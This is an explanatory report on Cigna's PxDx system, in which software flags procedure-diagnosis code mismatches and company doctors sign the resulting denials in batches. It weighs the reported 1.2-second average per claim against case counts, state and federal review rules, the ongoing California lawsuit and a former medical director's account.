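# Physician Sign-off Speed in Automated Health Insurance Claim Denials

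## How health insurers decide claims, and when a doctor must sign

After most doctor visits in the United States, the patient's health insurer receives a bill, called a claim, and decides whether to pay it. Software settles most claims without anyone reading them. But in many states, only a licensed doctor, usually one on the insurer's staff, may legally refuse payment on the grounds that the care was medically unjustified.

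Cigna, one of the largest U.S. insurers, handles claims for some low-cost tests and procedures through a process it calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on the bill, and company doctors sign the resulting denials in batches. In 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has called the news coverage "riddled with factual errors". A doctor's signature on a denial is supposed to be a check on the insurer, which works only if the doctor can refuse to sign.

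### From the clinic to the insurer

Nick van Terheyden, a physician who lives in Maryland, had a vitamin D blood test in the fall of 2021, after persistent bone pain led his doctor to suspect a deficiency. The test cost $350, and he expected his employer's health plan, which Cigna managed, to pay for it.

A claim for such a test gives the date, the price and two kinds of code. The procedure code identifies what the clinic did. The usual vitamin D test is 82306, in a numbering system that the American Medical Association maintains. The diagnosis code identifies the condition that prompted the test. It comes from the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, where codes beginning with E55 mean vitamin D deficiency and those beginning with N18 mean chronic kidney disease. The doctor's notes normally stay at the clinic unless the insurer asks for them.

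*How a medical claim is processed* (Southwell, 2026), a page from Cigna's newsroom, describes what the company does with the claim next. Cigna first checks that the form is complete and that the patient is a member. It then works out whether the plan covers the service, and at what price. Finally, it either pays the claim or "pends" it, meaning it holds the claim until the clinic supplies more information. Most claims go through automatically, and Cigna finishes 95% of them within 14 days.

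Whether a plan covers a test can depend on why the doctor ordered it. For many services, Cigna publishes a coverage policy that lists the diagnoses and conditions for which it considers the service medically necessary. Cigna's *Vitamin D Testing* (2026), in force since June 2026, covers the usual test for patients aged 18 or under or over 64, those with a "previously documented vitamin D deficiency", and those with a listed condition such as osteoporosis, chronic kidney disease or Crohn's disease. It then lists several pages of accepted diagnosis codes, and Cigna will not pay for "All other codes". A patient in his fifties with aching bones and no earlier diagnosis would not meet any of these criteria.

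Such a list puts into practice the broader condition of medical necessity, under which the plan pays only for clinically justified care. Cigna Healthcare's *Medical Necessity Definitions* defines medically necessary care as care that a physician "exercising prudent clinical judgment" would provide. The care must follow generally accepted standards, suit the patient's illness, and cost no more than an alternative at least as likely to produce an equivalent result. Whether care meets this definition depends on the particular patient, so a list of codes, which sorts patients into categories, can lead to a different decision.

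Cigna partly allows for this in its vitamin D policy. Under the policy, staff should review each request on its own merits, and medical directors, who are company doctors, "have discretion in making individual coverage determinations". Cigna also writes there that it will deny any claim without a listed code where coverage does not depend on specific circumstances.

### Medical and administrative denials

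An insurer can also refuse a claim for non-medical reasons, such as a missing code, a duplicate bill, or membership that had lapsed by the day of the visit. These refusals are administrative denials, in the broad sense of the term. Software or a clerk can decide them by looking up a fact, whereas a denial on medical grounds requires a judgement that the patient did not need the care.

Few public figures show how often insurers deny claims for administrative reasons and how often for medical ones. The fullest cover plans that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that these insurers denied 19% of claims from providers in their networks. Administrative problems made up 25% of the reasons they gave and medical necessity 5%,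 while the largest category, at 36%, was "other". (KFF counts a lapsed membership separately from the administrative reasons.) These are percentages of reasons, not claims, because an insurer can give several reasons for denying one claim. The shares also vary widely between insurers, and Molina Healthcare of Mississippi attributed 38% of its denials to medical necessity. The dataset excludes employer plans.

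A mismatch between a procedure code and a diagnosis code is hard to place on either side of this divide. Software can find one by checking a table, much as it would find a missing date. But Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was not "medically necessary", which is a medical ground, and the rules about doctors apply to denials made on medical grounds.

Some plans require approval before the patient receives care, a step called prior authorization, and a refusal at that stage can mean the patient goes without. Post-service review happens after the clinic has provided the care and sent its bill, so the dispute is over money. PxDx is a post-service review, and Cigna stresses that it therefore denies nobody treatment. Cigna also says that most patients pay nothing extra, because providers in its network should not bill them after a PxDx denial, but van Terheyden received a bill for the full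 $350.

### Why the last step belongs to a doctor

Staff review the claims that the software does not pay, and each stage of review costs more than the one before. According to Southwell, a claims specialist at Cigna looks at the claim first and requests any missing information. If the claim needs a clinical check, the specialist passes it to a registered nurse, a medical director or both. Former insurance executives described a similar process across the industry to ProPublica, in which the nurse screens claims and the medical director decides them. They estimated that processing a denial this way costs up to a few hundred dollars. That is about the price of a vitamin D test, and Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills than to deny them this way.

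In many states, a nurse's review is not enough to deny a claim. Minnesota Statutes' *Staff and Program Qualifications* (2025) allows nurses to review cases but requires a physician to "review and make" a denial for clinical reasons, with exceptions such as prescription drugs, where a pharmacist may decide. In general, the physician must hold an unrestricted Minnesota licence and work in a specialty that typically treats the condition, and should be reasonably available by telephone to the patient's own doctor. The legislature amended this part of the statute in 2026. Oklahoma Statutes (2026) requires a physician or a licensed mental health professional to make every "adverse determination", the legal term for a denial.

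Other states have narrower rules. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Health care insurers requirements; medical directors*, a medical director must explain, sign and bear responsibility for any refusal of prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity. Arkansas requires a physician to make any decision to refuse prior authorization, according to a chart of state laws from NAIC, the association of state insurance commissioners. Neither provision covers bills for care the patient has already had.

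The rule probably exists because whether a patient needed a test is a clinical question, and a doctor has the training to notice when someone falls outside the usual categories. A signature also ties the refusal to one identifiable person, who has a licence to lose. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use professional expertise to approve or deny the claim. A review of that kind would add clinical judgment that the software could not provide.

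### Who medical directors are

Medical directors are doctors employed by an insurer to decide whether it will pay for care. They do not examine the patient but can overrule the doctor who did. ProPublica found in a second investigation that many states require medical directors to have a medical licence but otherwise let the insurer decide whom to appoint. An anesthesiologist may therefore rule on an oncologist's request. Patients usually learn the medical director's name only when the denial arrives.

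Medical director jobs at insurers attract doctors who have burned out on clinical practice, started a family or retired from treating patients. The hours are regular, with no night shifts, and the job site Glassdoor puts median pay at the large insurers at around $300,000 a year. One medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year, or roughly 40 per working day, according to court testimony in a case about the insurer Aetna.

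Insurers argue that medical directors steer patients away from unnecessary or risky care, and from expensive treatments when a cheaper one works equally well. Many medical directors told reporters that they find this work rewarding. Cigna says that all of its medical directors are board-certified, meaning that a specialty board has examined and approved them. In an American Medical Association survey, however, only 2% of doctors said that insurers' doctors were "always" appropriately qualified to assess the treatment, and more than a third said "rarely" or "never". The respondents are the doctors whom medical directors overrule, which is a reason to discount these figures somewhat, though perhaps not by much.

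A treating doctor can usually ask to speak to the insurer's medical director, in what insurers call a peer-to-peer review. One such call concerned proton beam therapy for a woman with a rare cancer at the base of her skull. Her oncologist testified that Aetna's medical director conceded the oncologist might be right about the treatment but said he "can't do anything about it" because it did not comply with an Aetna guideline. The medical director testified that he could not recall the details, and that he would never tell a treating doctor he was right about a treatment Aetna was denying. If the oncologist's account is accurate, a qualified physician reviewed the request but did not believe he could approve it on his own judgement.

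### Whose money it is

Many employers fund their own health plans. They pay for their workers' care with company money and hire an insurer to process the claims, so the insurer named on a member's card is often not the company paying the bills. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 71% of workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, and that the share is 85% at firms with 200 or more workers. In the document for one such plan, Cigna (2023) tells members that it administers the claims but does not insure the benefits, and that "insurance company" means their employer.

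Under these plans, the employer pays the claims Cigna approves and keeps the money when Cigna denies one. The cost of a denied claim then falls on the clinic or, if the clinic is allowed to bill for it, on the patient. Cigna concludes that it "does not profit by denying claims" because the savings go to its clients. This is a fair description of where the money for a single blood test goes in a self-funded plan, but it fits less well where Cigna insures the plan itself and pays claims from its own funds. Even as an administrator, Cigna has to win and keep employers as customers, which it does partly by offering lower medical costs. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

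Self-funding also changes which law applies. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) is the federal law that governs most employer-sponsored benefit plans. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation* explains that ERISA covers plans from private employers and unions, but not Medicare, Medicaid or the plans that governments provide for their own staff. States regulate insurance, but ERISA largely prevents them from applying their insurance laws to plans that employers fund themselves. A state rule that a doctor must make the denial may therefore not protect a worker whose employer pays the claims.

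The federal rule on claims under ERISA, eCFR's *Claims procedure*, also does not require a doctor or other health professional to take part in the first denial of a medical claim. That requirement begins on appeal. A plan generally has 15 days to decide a request for prior authorization and 30 days to deny a post-service claim, with one extension possible. When it denies a claim, it must give the patient specific reasons. If the ground is medical necessity, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge.

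### After a denial

The quickest remedy is to resubmit the claim. A clinic that left something out or chose the wrong code can correct the bill, and Cigna says it automatically pays a PxDx claim resubmitted with an accepted diagnosis code. This helps only when an accepted code accurately describes the patient's condition. Van Terheyden's test confirmed a deficiency, which is on Cigna's current list of codes, but the written criterion beside it requires a previously documented deficiency.

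A patient whose claim is denied can make an internal appeal, which asks the plan to reconsider. Either the patient or the provider can appeal a denial based on medical necessity, according to Cigna Healthcare's *Appeals and Disputes Policy and Procedures*. Under the eCFR rule, the patient has at least 180 days to appeal and can submit new records. The person who decides the appeal must not be the person who made the first decision or their subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the denial rested on a medical judgement, the decider must consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and had no part in the original denial.

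Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial in April 2022. Cigna explained that his records "did not show you had a previously documented Vitamin D deficiency". Such a deficiency would have been difficult to document without the test.

After a failed internal appeal, patients can take certain kinds of dispute to an external reviewer, who is independent of the insurer. Van Terheyden did, and in late June, seven months after his blood test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid. Very few patients reach external review. KFF found that in 2024, people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims to their insurer, and took about 4% of the denials upheld on appeal to an external reviewer.

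## How PxDx pays and denies claims

Van Terheyden's vitamin D claim went through PxDx. Since 2023, Cigna has described the process on its website and in court filings. The other main account comes from former Cigna employees, several of them anonymous, who spoke to ProPublica. The two accounts mostly match on what the software does but differ on what the doctor does afterwards.

### The list and the match

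PxDx depends on a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each. Cigna said in a July 2023 fact sheet that the list covers about 50 procedures and that the accepted diagnoses come from its published coverage policies. Vitamin D testing alone had more than 200 accepted diagnosis codes. Former employees said the procedures typically cost a few hundred dollars each.

Cigna's fact sheet lists vitamin D tests, chemical peels and dermabrasion (sanding away the outer layers of skin) as examples of services it checks with PxDx. According to ProPublica, Cigna also added a test of the autonomic nervous system to PxDx. In its formal answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx on claims for drug tests in 2016 and 2023.

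The medical case for such a list is stronger for some of these procedures than for others. A chemical peel may be cosmetic or medical, and the diagnosis is a sensible way to tell which. But a vitamin D test may have to come before the diagnosis that would justify it, as van Terheyden found. Cigna replies that the test does not improve treatment for patients without a listed diagnosis, citing research by the American Board of Internal Medicine.

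When a clinic bills for a listed procedure, the software looks up the clinic's diagnosis code. If the list pairs that code with the procedure, Cigna pays automatically. Cigna says this happens to 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims* gives the second figure as about 1%.

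These small percentages are consistent with the 300,000 denials that ProPublica reported for the first two months of 2022. If the software paid 94% of the claims it checked and the denials were the remaining 6%, Cigna checked about 5 million claims in those two months (300,000 ÷ 0.06). If the denials were also less than 1% of all claims, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in total over the same period.

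Five million claims is more than one for every four of Cigna's 18 million members, which seems high for two months and about 50 procedures. The list may include some very common tests, or Cigna may count each line of a bill as a claim. The fact sheet also gives no dates for its 94% figure, so the software may have been paying a smaller share in early 2022.

### What the doctor sees

If the list does not accept the code, the claim goes to a medical director. Muney, whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". According to ProPublica, the software denied payment and sent the denial to a medical director, who rejected the claim without opening the patient's file.

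Cigna's fullest account of this step is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides of the California case summarised their positions. Cigna's lawyers wrote that PxDx sends mismatched claims to medical directors "for their review and sign-off". They said the doctor reviews the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and can approve the denial if they agree that the care was unnecessary. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called this "incorrect".

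Cigna and the former employees disagree less than it seems about what the doctor reviews. Cigna's list does not include medical records, and the former employees say that medical directors saw none. The software has already compared the diagnosis code with the policy, so a doctor who looks at the same two things can do little more than confirm the mismatch. How much the doctor's review can add therefore depends largely on the "other basic information", which Cigna's lawyers did not specify. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. The patient's age could matter too, since it is one of the criteria in Cigna's current vitamin D policy.

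The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) lists what a more detailed review might consider, including the patient's medical and surgical history, the order of events and any complications. A bill contains almost none of this, so the doctor would have to ask the clinic for records. Cigna does ask for them in other cases. One plaintiff, Cristina Thornhill, had gene expression profiling after finding an asymmetric mole. In a motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) said it had requested her medical records and closed the claim when they did not arrive. Cigna offered this as evidence that her claim had not gone through PxDx.

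### The batch and the signature

Medical directors sign many PxDx denials at once with a single electronic signature. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds. The plaintiffs allege batches of "hundreds or thousands" of claims. Cigna says that each mismatched claim goes to a physician for individual review and that no more than 50 are sent at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, an article in the trade publication Becker's.

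The lower number, 50, is better supported. The former doctor gave it while criticising Cigna, four months before Cigna gave the same figure. The plaintiffs cite no source for theirs, and they took many of their facts from ProPublica's article, which mentions no batch larger than 50.

A limit of 50 claims per click does not restrict how many times a doctor can click. Under that limit, 300,000 denials in two months would have required at least 6,000 clicks. The limit also does not show that the doctor considered each claim separately. To do that, the doctor would have to read all 50 before clicking and be able to remove any that Cigna should pay. Cigna's fact sheet does not describe a way to remove claims.

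### The letter

Once the doctor has signed, Cigna sends a denial letter. By Cigna's account, the letter gives the specific reason for the denial, identifies the coverage policy and explains how to appeal. It also tells the physician that the claim can be resubmitted with another diagnosis code.

The plaintiffs object that the letters routinely fail to disclose PxDx's role. But Cigna pointed out in its motion to dismiss that two of the plaintiffs had described letters that mentioned PxDx, so at least some letters apparently did disclose it.

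Patients have little way of knowing which internal process an insurer used to deny their claims. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Thornhill, believed that PxDx had denied theirs, but Cigna produced records indicating that it had not. One of them had received ultrasounds that, according to Cigna's records, her plan did not cover. Cigna refused to pay for another's fertility treatment because of a "missing or invalid" code. The court dismissed all three from the case.

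### Where PxDx came from

Muney, a former pediatrician, spent decades advising insurers and private equity firms on cutting health plan costs. He told ProPublica that when he was an executive at UnitedHealthcare, his group built a similar system that let its doctors deny claims quickly in bulk. UnitedHealthcare responded that its technology complies with the law, but did not directly say whether it uses a system like Cigna's.

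In 2010, Muney was managing health insurance for companies owned by Blackstone, a private equity firm, when Cigna recruited him to look for savings. He later became Cigna's chief medical officer. Cigna had been paying some small bills to avoid the cost of reviewing them. The PxDx list let it refuse some of these bills cheaply, because no doctor had to open a file.

Some Cigna executives doubted that such quick denials were legal. "We thought it might fall into a legal gray zone," said a former official who helped conceive the system. He told ProPublica that the team sent the idea to Cigna's legal department, which approved it. His anonymous account is the only public evidence of that review, and it does not give the lawyers' reasoning.

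Cigna, however, says it created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". In a statement quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, it added that the process leaves medical directors more time for complex reviews. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, was not convinced by the explanation about faster payment. "They were paying all these claims before," he told ProPublica. "Then they weren't."

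An internal presentation from 2014 supports Howrigon, at least for one procedure. Cigna was considering adding the autonomic nerve test to the list, and the presentation summed up its practice at the time as "Pay for all conditions without review." PxDx was therefore unlikely to speed up payment of those claims. It may have sped up payment for other procedures, if Cigna's staff had previously checked those claims by hand.

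### Why the small denials paid

The nerve test takes about an hour and costs a few hundred dollars. It checks the patient's heart rate, sweating and balance, which can help reveal nerve damage from diabetes or an autoimmune disease. Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna added the test, although according to the presentation these denials would "create a negative customer experience".

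The estimated saving is about $135 per denial. The former executives estimated that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, and Cigna would have spent $1.2 million more than it saved.

The executives' estimate may be high. If a medical director earns $300,000 a year and decides 10,000 cases, as in the Aetna testimony, the doctor's pay is only $30 per case. Nurses, administration and requests for records would have to account for the rest of the estimate. But even a $100 review would have used up about three-quarters of the saving. Batch sign-off removed nearly all of that cost, which made denials of this size worthwhile.

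Cigna could have afforded to have a doctor spend a full minute checking the information on the bill before each PxDx denial. A medical director paid $300,000 a year costs about $2.50 a minute, so a minute on each of the 17,800 nerve-test denials would have cost around $45,000, or 2% of the saving. At that pace, about 15 doctors working full time could have handled all 300,000 denials in early 2022. At the pace in the Aetna testimony, Cigna would have needed about 180. Muney said that requiring doctors to review each rejection manually would mean "hiring many more medical directors", which is true if the review involves opening files.

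The savings also depended on few patients appealing, because an appeal requires the kind of review that PxDx was designed to avoid. Howrigon thought the insurer's logic was obvious: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" In one corporate document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For the nerve test, that would be about 900 appeals a year. If each cost $300 to process, Cigna would spend about $270,000 and keep most of the $2.4 million in savings, before counting any denials it reversed.

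Cigna responds that its clients keep the savings and can use them to hold down premiums or offer more benefits. That fits self-funded plans, but the plaintiffs allege that Cigna funded five of their six plans. For the three plaintiffs still in the case in 2025, Cigna admitted only that it had administered the plans. Cigna also employs the medical directors, so cheaper reviews save it money regardless of who pays the claims.

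### Whether PxDx is an algorithm

In a July press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Its fact sheet calls PxDx "simple sorting technology", and its 2025 answer to the lawsuit again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. ProPublica and the plaintiffs call it an algorithm.

Cigna and its former employees both describe PxDx as applying a list that people wrote. It looks up a code in the list, then either pays the claim or forwards it. This makes it an algorithm in the computer science sense, which is any definite series of steps that turns an input into an output. Neither Cigna nor its former employees describe it as a system that has learned from past data to make predictions, which is what "algorithm" often suggests in news stories about insurers. By both accounts, anyone with the coverage policy could work out in advance which codes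 PxDx will accept.

The plaintiffs care about the word because they argue that California law requires licensed physicians, "not computers", to decide whether care is medically necessary. But the word does little to settle that argument, because even simple software has in effect made the decision if the doctor merely confirms whatever it flagged.

### Whether Medicare does the same

Cigna says that PxDx is "largely based on" processes at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. According to Cigna, when a doctor bills CMS with a diagnosis code that Medicare's coverage guidelines do not accept for the procedure, CMS "will administratively deny the claim", and the doctor cannot discuss the decision with another physician. ProPublica reported that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block wrongly coded claims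 but do not reject payment on medical grounds.

Both descriptions involve an automatic check of codes, so this part of PxDx is not unique to Cigna. ProPublica's distinction is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because if Medicare covers a test for one diagnosis but not another, that presumably reflects a medical view about who needs the test, even if the refusal counts as administrative.

But the comparison leaves out the doctor's role in PxDx, which is what the dispute is about. Cigna describes the Medicare denial as involving no doctor. Its own denial letters carry a doctor's name and tell patients that their care was not medically necessary. Cigna presents the doctor's involvement as an advantage over Medicare, because its medical directors review the mismatches and can discuss them with the treating physician. That discussion could help a physician who calls. For everyone else, the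 advantage depends on whether the medical director does anything the software has not already done.

### Whether Cigna still uses PxDx

Cigna continued to use PxDx after ProPublica published its investigation in March 2023. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna admitted that PxDx had reviewed a claim for drug tests from late April 2023. Cigna denied that claim in a letter around 30 May. In July 2023, Cigna still described the process in the present tense.

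Cigna's later statements are less clear about whether it still uses PxDx. In the 2025 answer, Cigna admitted that it "has used" PxDx. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, its lawyers switched tenses, writing that PxDx "was designed" to speed up approvals but that the letters "include" the reasons for a denial. They did not say whether Cigna had stopped using or changed the process. Cigna's vitamin D policy of June 2026 still relies on a list of accepted codes, so it remains suited to PxDx, although Cigna could enforce it in other ways.

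The answer may come out in the lawsuit. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had given the plaintiffs nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and their lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The two sides scheduled the testimony of Cigna's remaining corporate representative for 13 to 15 October 2026.

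## What the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim measures

The figure comes from an internal Cigna spreadsheet seen by reporters from ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The spreadsheet covers January and February 2022 and lists the company's medical directors by name, with a number of cases for each in a column headed "PxDx". The reporters published both case counts and an average time per case. The counts are easier to interpret than the more famous average and are better evidence of how little time the doctors had.

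### The case counts

The doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, according to ProPublica. A second medical director handled more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. Together, the three account for about 264,000 of the roughly 300,000 denials. Cigna sent its monthly dashboard to more than 70 doctors, so a few of them apparently did most of the PxDx sign-offs.

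These counts limit the average time the doctors can have spent on each claim, whether or not the 1.2-second figure is accurate. A full-time employee works about 340 hours in two months. If the doctor with 121,000 denials had done nothing else in that time, he or she could have spent about 10 seconds on each claim. Working 12 hours a day without a day off would have raised that to 21 seconds. The other two doctors, working normal full-time schedules, could have spent at most about 15 and 19 seconds per claim.

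This calculation assumes that the column counts denials. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that it does, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

### Where the average came from

ProPublica's original article attributes the average of 1.2 seconds to "the documents". In *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) attribute it to "internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast [the doctors] worked". Neither article explains whether Cigna timed its doctors or someone calculated the average from other numbers.

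The figure of 1.2 seconds is exactly 0.02 minutes, so the reporters may have converted it from a time that Cigna assigned to each PxDx case. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Cigna dashboards for the same two months, which are probably the same documents. On these, Cigna assigned each type of task a "handle time", such as four minutes for a prior authorization.

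This is an inference, because the reporters did not publish a handle time for PxDx. The match between the two numbers is weak evidence, since one in six figures given to a tenth of a second converts to a whole number of hundredths of a minute. The better reason to suspect an assigned time is that the dashboards contained assigned times for other tasks.

Cigna may have arrived at 0.02 minutes per claim by estimating one minute per batch and dividing by 50, which it says is the maximum number of claims in a batch. No source describes it doing so.

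If 1.2 seconds is an assigned handle time rounded to 0.02 minutes, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5 seconds. Its meaning would also depend on what a handle time is. Cigna says handle times are the average its doctors took, which would make 1.2 seconds the company's estimate of their speed. Former medical directors say they are maximums, in which case the doctors may have been faster.

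One former Cigna doctor recalled signing 50 claims in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, which is six times as fast as the 1.2-second average. The doctor may have been speaking loosely or describing only the click, while the average could also include the time it took to open each batch.

The original article also had a counter showing how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the reader had the page open. A printout in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025) shows 6,618 claims after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds, or 1.2 claims per second. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the counter would have shown about 4,600. The counter was probably wrong, because the reporters repeated "1.2 seconds" in later articles. If it was right, the average was about 0.8 seconds per claim. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, said "an average of under 2 seconds" in PBS News Hour's *How algorithms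 are used to deny health insurance claims* (2023), which is consistent with both figures.

### Signing a batch and judging a claim

A doctor who signs 50 claims in 10 seconds has looked at a screen for 10 seconds and clicked once. The average is 0.2 seconds per claim, but the doctor did not look at each claim for that long, and the average does not show that the doctor read any of them.

The average is more useful for estimating total time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The doctor who denied 121,000 claims over the two months would have spent about 40 hours on them, or roughly an hour per working day. That would have left most of the day for other cases, which fits Cigna's statement that the process gives medical directors more time for complex reviews.

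The time spent on each claim can also differ from the average, since a doctor might pass over most of a batch and stop at one that looks odd. But in 100 hours, doctors could have stopped at only a small share of the claims. If each stop took four minutes, 100 hours would be enough for 1,500 claims, or one in 200, with no time for the rest.

The spreadsheet does not show how long a doctor needs to judge a claim, which depends on what information the doctor has and how unusual the patient is. Most adults read about four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words. In that time, an experienced medical director might read a procedure code and a diagnosis code and see that they do not match, but the software has already found that mismatch. Reading even a short clinical note would take far longer.

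### What a slower review would have taken

The table shows how much work 300,000 denials would have involved at different speeds. Its figures are based on the assumption that each doctor works about 340 hours over the two months, all of them on PxDx.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 seconds (former doctor's account) | 17 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.2 seconds (reported average) | 100 | fewer than 1 |
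| 30 seconds | 2,500 | about 7 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | about 60 |
| 12 minutes (Aetna testimony) | 60,000 | about 180 |

In thirty seconds, a doctor could read the details on a bill and check them against a familiar coverage policy. Reviewing the claims at that pace would have occupied about seven doctors, a tenth of those who received the dashboard.

Cigna's dashboard listed a handle time of four minutes for a prior authorization. Spending that long on every PxDx denial would have occupied most of the doctors on the dashboard and cost about $10 per claim in doctors' pay, not counting the cost of obtaining records from clinics.

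The last row uses the pace of 10,000 cases a year from the Aetna testimony. Cigna's busiest PxDx signer reached that number about every five days. ProPublica made a similar comparison, noting that some Cigna doctors had ruled on more than 10,000 cases in a month without opening the patient's file.

The Aetna figure is a poor standard for judging PxDx. Medical directors also decide requests for surgery and cancer treatment, which should take much longer to review than a bill for a vitamin D test. The testimony also doesn't establish that 12 minutes was enough for the cases at Aetna. But the comparison does show that signing PxDx denials was very different from the case-by-case work that medical directors usually do.

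### Whether the figure is wrong

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure but has not given a different one in its main public responses. In May 2023, according to Rucker and colleagues, it gave the reporters four examples of what it considered misleading or missing from their article. One was that the article described a refusal to pay as a denial of care, and none concerned the time per claim. Cigna's July 2023 fact sheet lists eight "key facts" about PxDx but gives no review time.

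Cigna later objected more directly, telling Rucker and Armstrong in 2024 that their copy of the dashboard was "inaccurate" and that calculations based on it might be too. When they asked what was inaccurate, Cigna would not say. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* of May 2025, Cigna's lawyers wrote that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, would show that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate.

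Cigna's failure to give another figure does not prove that the reporters were right, since a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to say little. But to show that its doctors averaged even 30 seconds per claim, Cigna would have to show that the case counts are wrong or measure something other than denials. At that average, the doctor with 121,000 denials would have spent about 1,000 hours on them, or 17 hours a day for 59 days.

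The "PxDx" column might, for example, include claims that the software paid. Cigna says the software pays 94% of the claims it checks. If that share applied here, only about 18,000 of the 300,000 cases would be denials. The busiest doctor would have had about 7,300 of them and, working full time, could have spent nearly three minutes on each. This reading would also avoid the odd implication that Cigna checked 5 million claims in two months for only about 50 procedures.

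But this explanation conflicts with what the former doctors said about the column. It would also be strange for Cigna to credit a named doctor with payments that no doctor had handled. If the explanation were correct, Cigna could have given it when the reporters asked about the numbers.

Computer logs of when each doctor opened and signed each batch would be much better evidence than the spreadsheet. Cigna would hold any such logs, and they may emerge in the California case. In the *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs produce their first expert reports by 29 October and that Cigna produce its own by 11 January 2027.

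### Whether the speed matters

Cigna's lawyers also argue that the figure would not support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were accurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, they wrote that medical directors could review claims efficiently because they relied on coverage policies based on peer-reviewed research. Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, similarly told ProPublica that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

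A fast denial can be correct. If a plan does not cover cosmetic chemical peels, a claim for one should be denied no matter how long the doctor looks at it. But this justifies the speed of PxDx in general only if the list of accepted codes gives the right answer for nearly every claim it flags, so that a doctor who took longer would deny almost all the same claims. The time per claim is not evidence either way. Van Terheyden's claim is at least one exception, since the outside doctor who read his medical record reached the opposite conclusion.

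The argument also weakens Cigna's case for having doctors in the process. If the denials are correct because the policy is correct, the doctor's signature adds very little. A doctor can improve on the software's result only with enough time and information to notice when the policy does not fit the patient. The case counts suggest that the busiest doctors had at most a few seconds per claim, unless they did almost no other work.

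## Time allotments and productivity scores for Cigna's medical directors

Cigna's medical directors also decide cases one at a time, and Cigna tracked that work too. The fullest account comes from Debby Day, a doctor who worked there from November 2005 until late spring 2022. Rucker and Armstrong reported it in April 2024 for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drawing on emails, a recorded phone call, her recollections, and two months of Cigna's own figures for its doctors' output.

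Day said that Cigna pressed her to review files too quickly. Nurses at Cigna prepared the files, which were mostly requests for prior authorization. Her complaint did not concern PxDx, and unlike the doctors who signed PxDx denials, she could read the patient's medical records before deciding.

### The files Day reviewed

Nurses at Cigna could approve a request without asking a doctor. Day received the requests that a nurse wanted to deny or was unsure about. In her early years, she worked in an office in Raleigh, North Carolina, where she could consult specialists down the hallway. She said she felt no pressure then except to make the right decision.

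She was willing to deny care. A couple of years into the job, she noticed doctors prescribing intravenous immunoglobulin, an expensive treatment for patients with weakened immune systems, in cases where it made no medical sense. Cigna had no policy on the treatment, so she wrote one. She said that the policy saved millions of dollars and that Cigna rewarded her with bonuses and stock options.

Cigna later closed its regional offices, and the medical directors worked from home. It also moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines. Day said that the files from those nurses increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials. In one, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. In another, a nurse recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck as medically unnecessary, though the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan.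 Day also handled an appeal involving a patient with toenail fungus, in which Cigna had refused to pay for a test on the grounds that it was unnecessary for a sexually transmitted disease.

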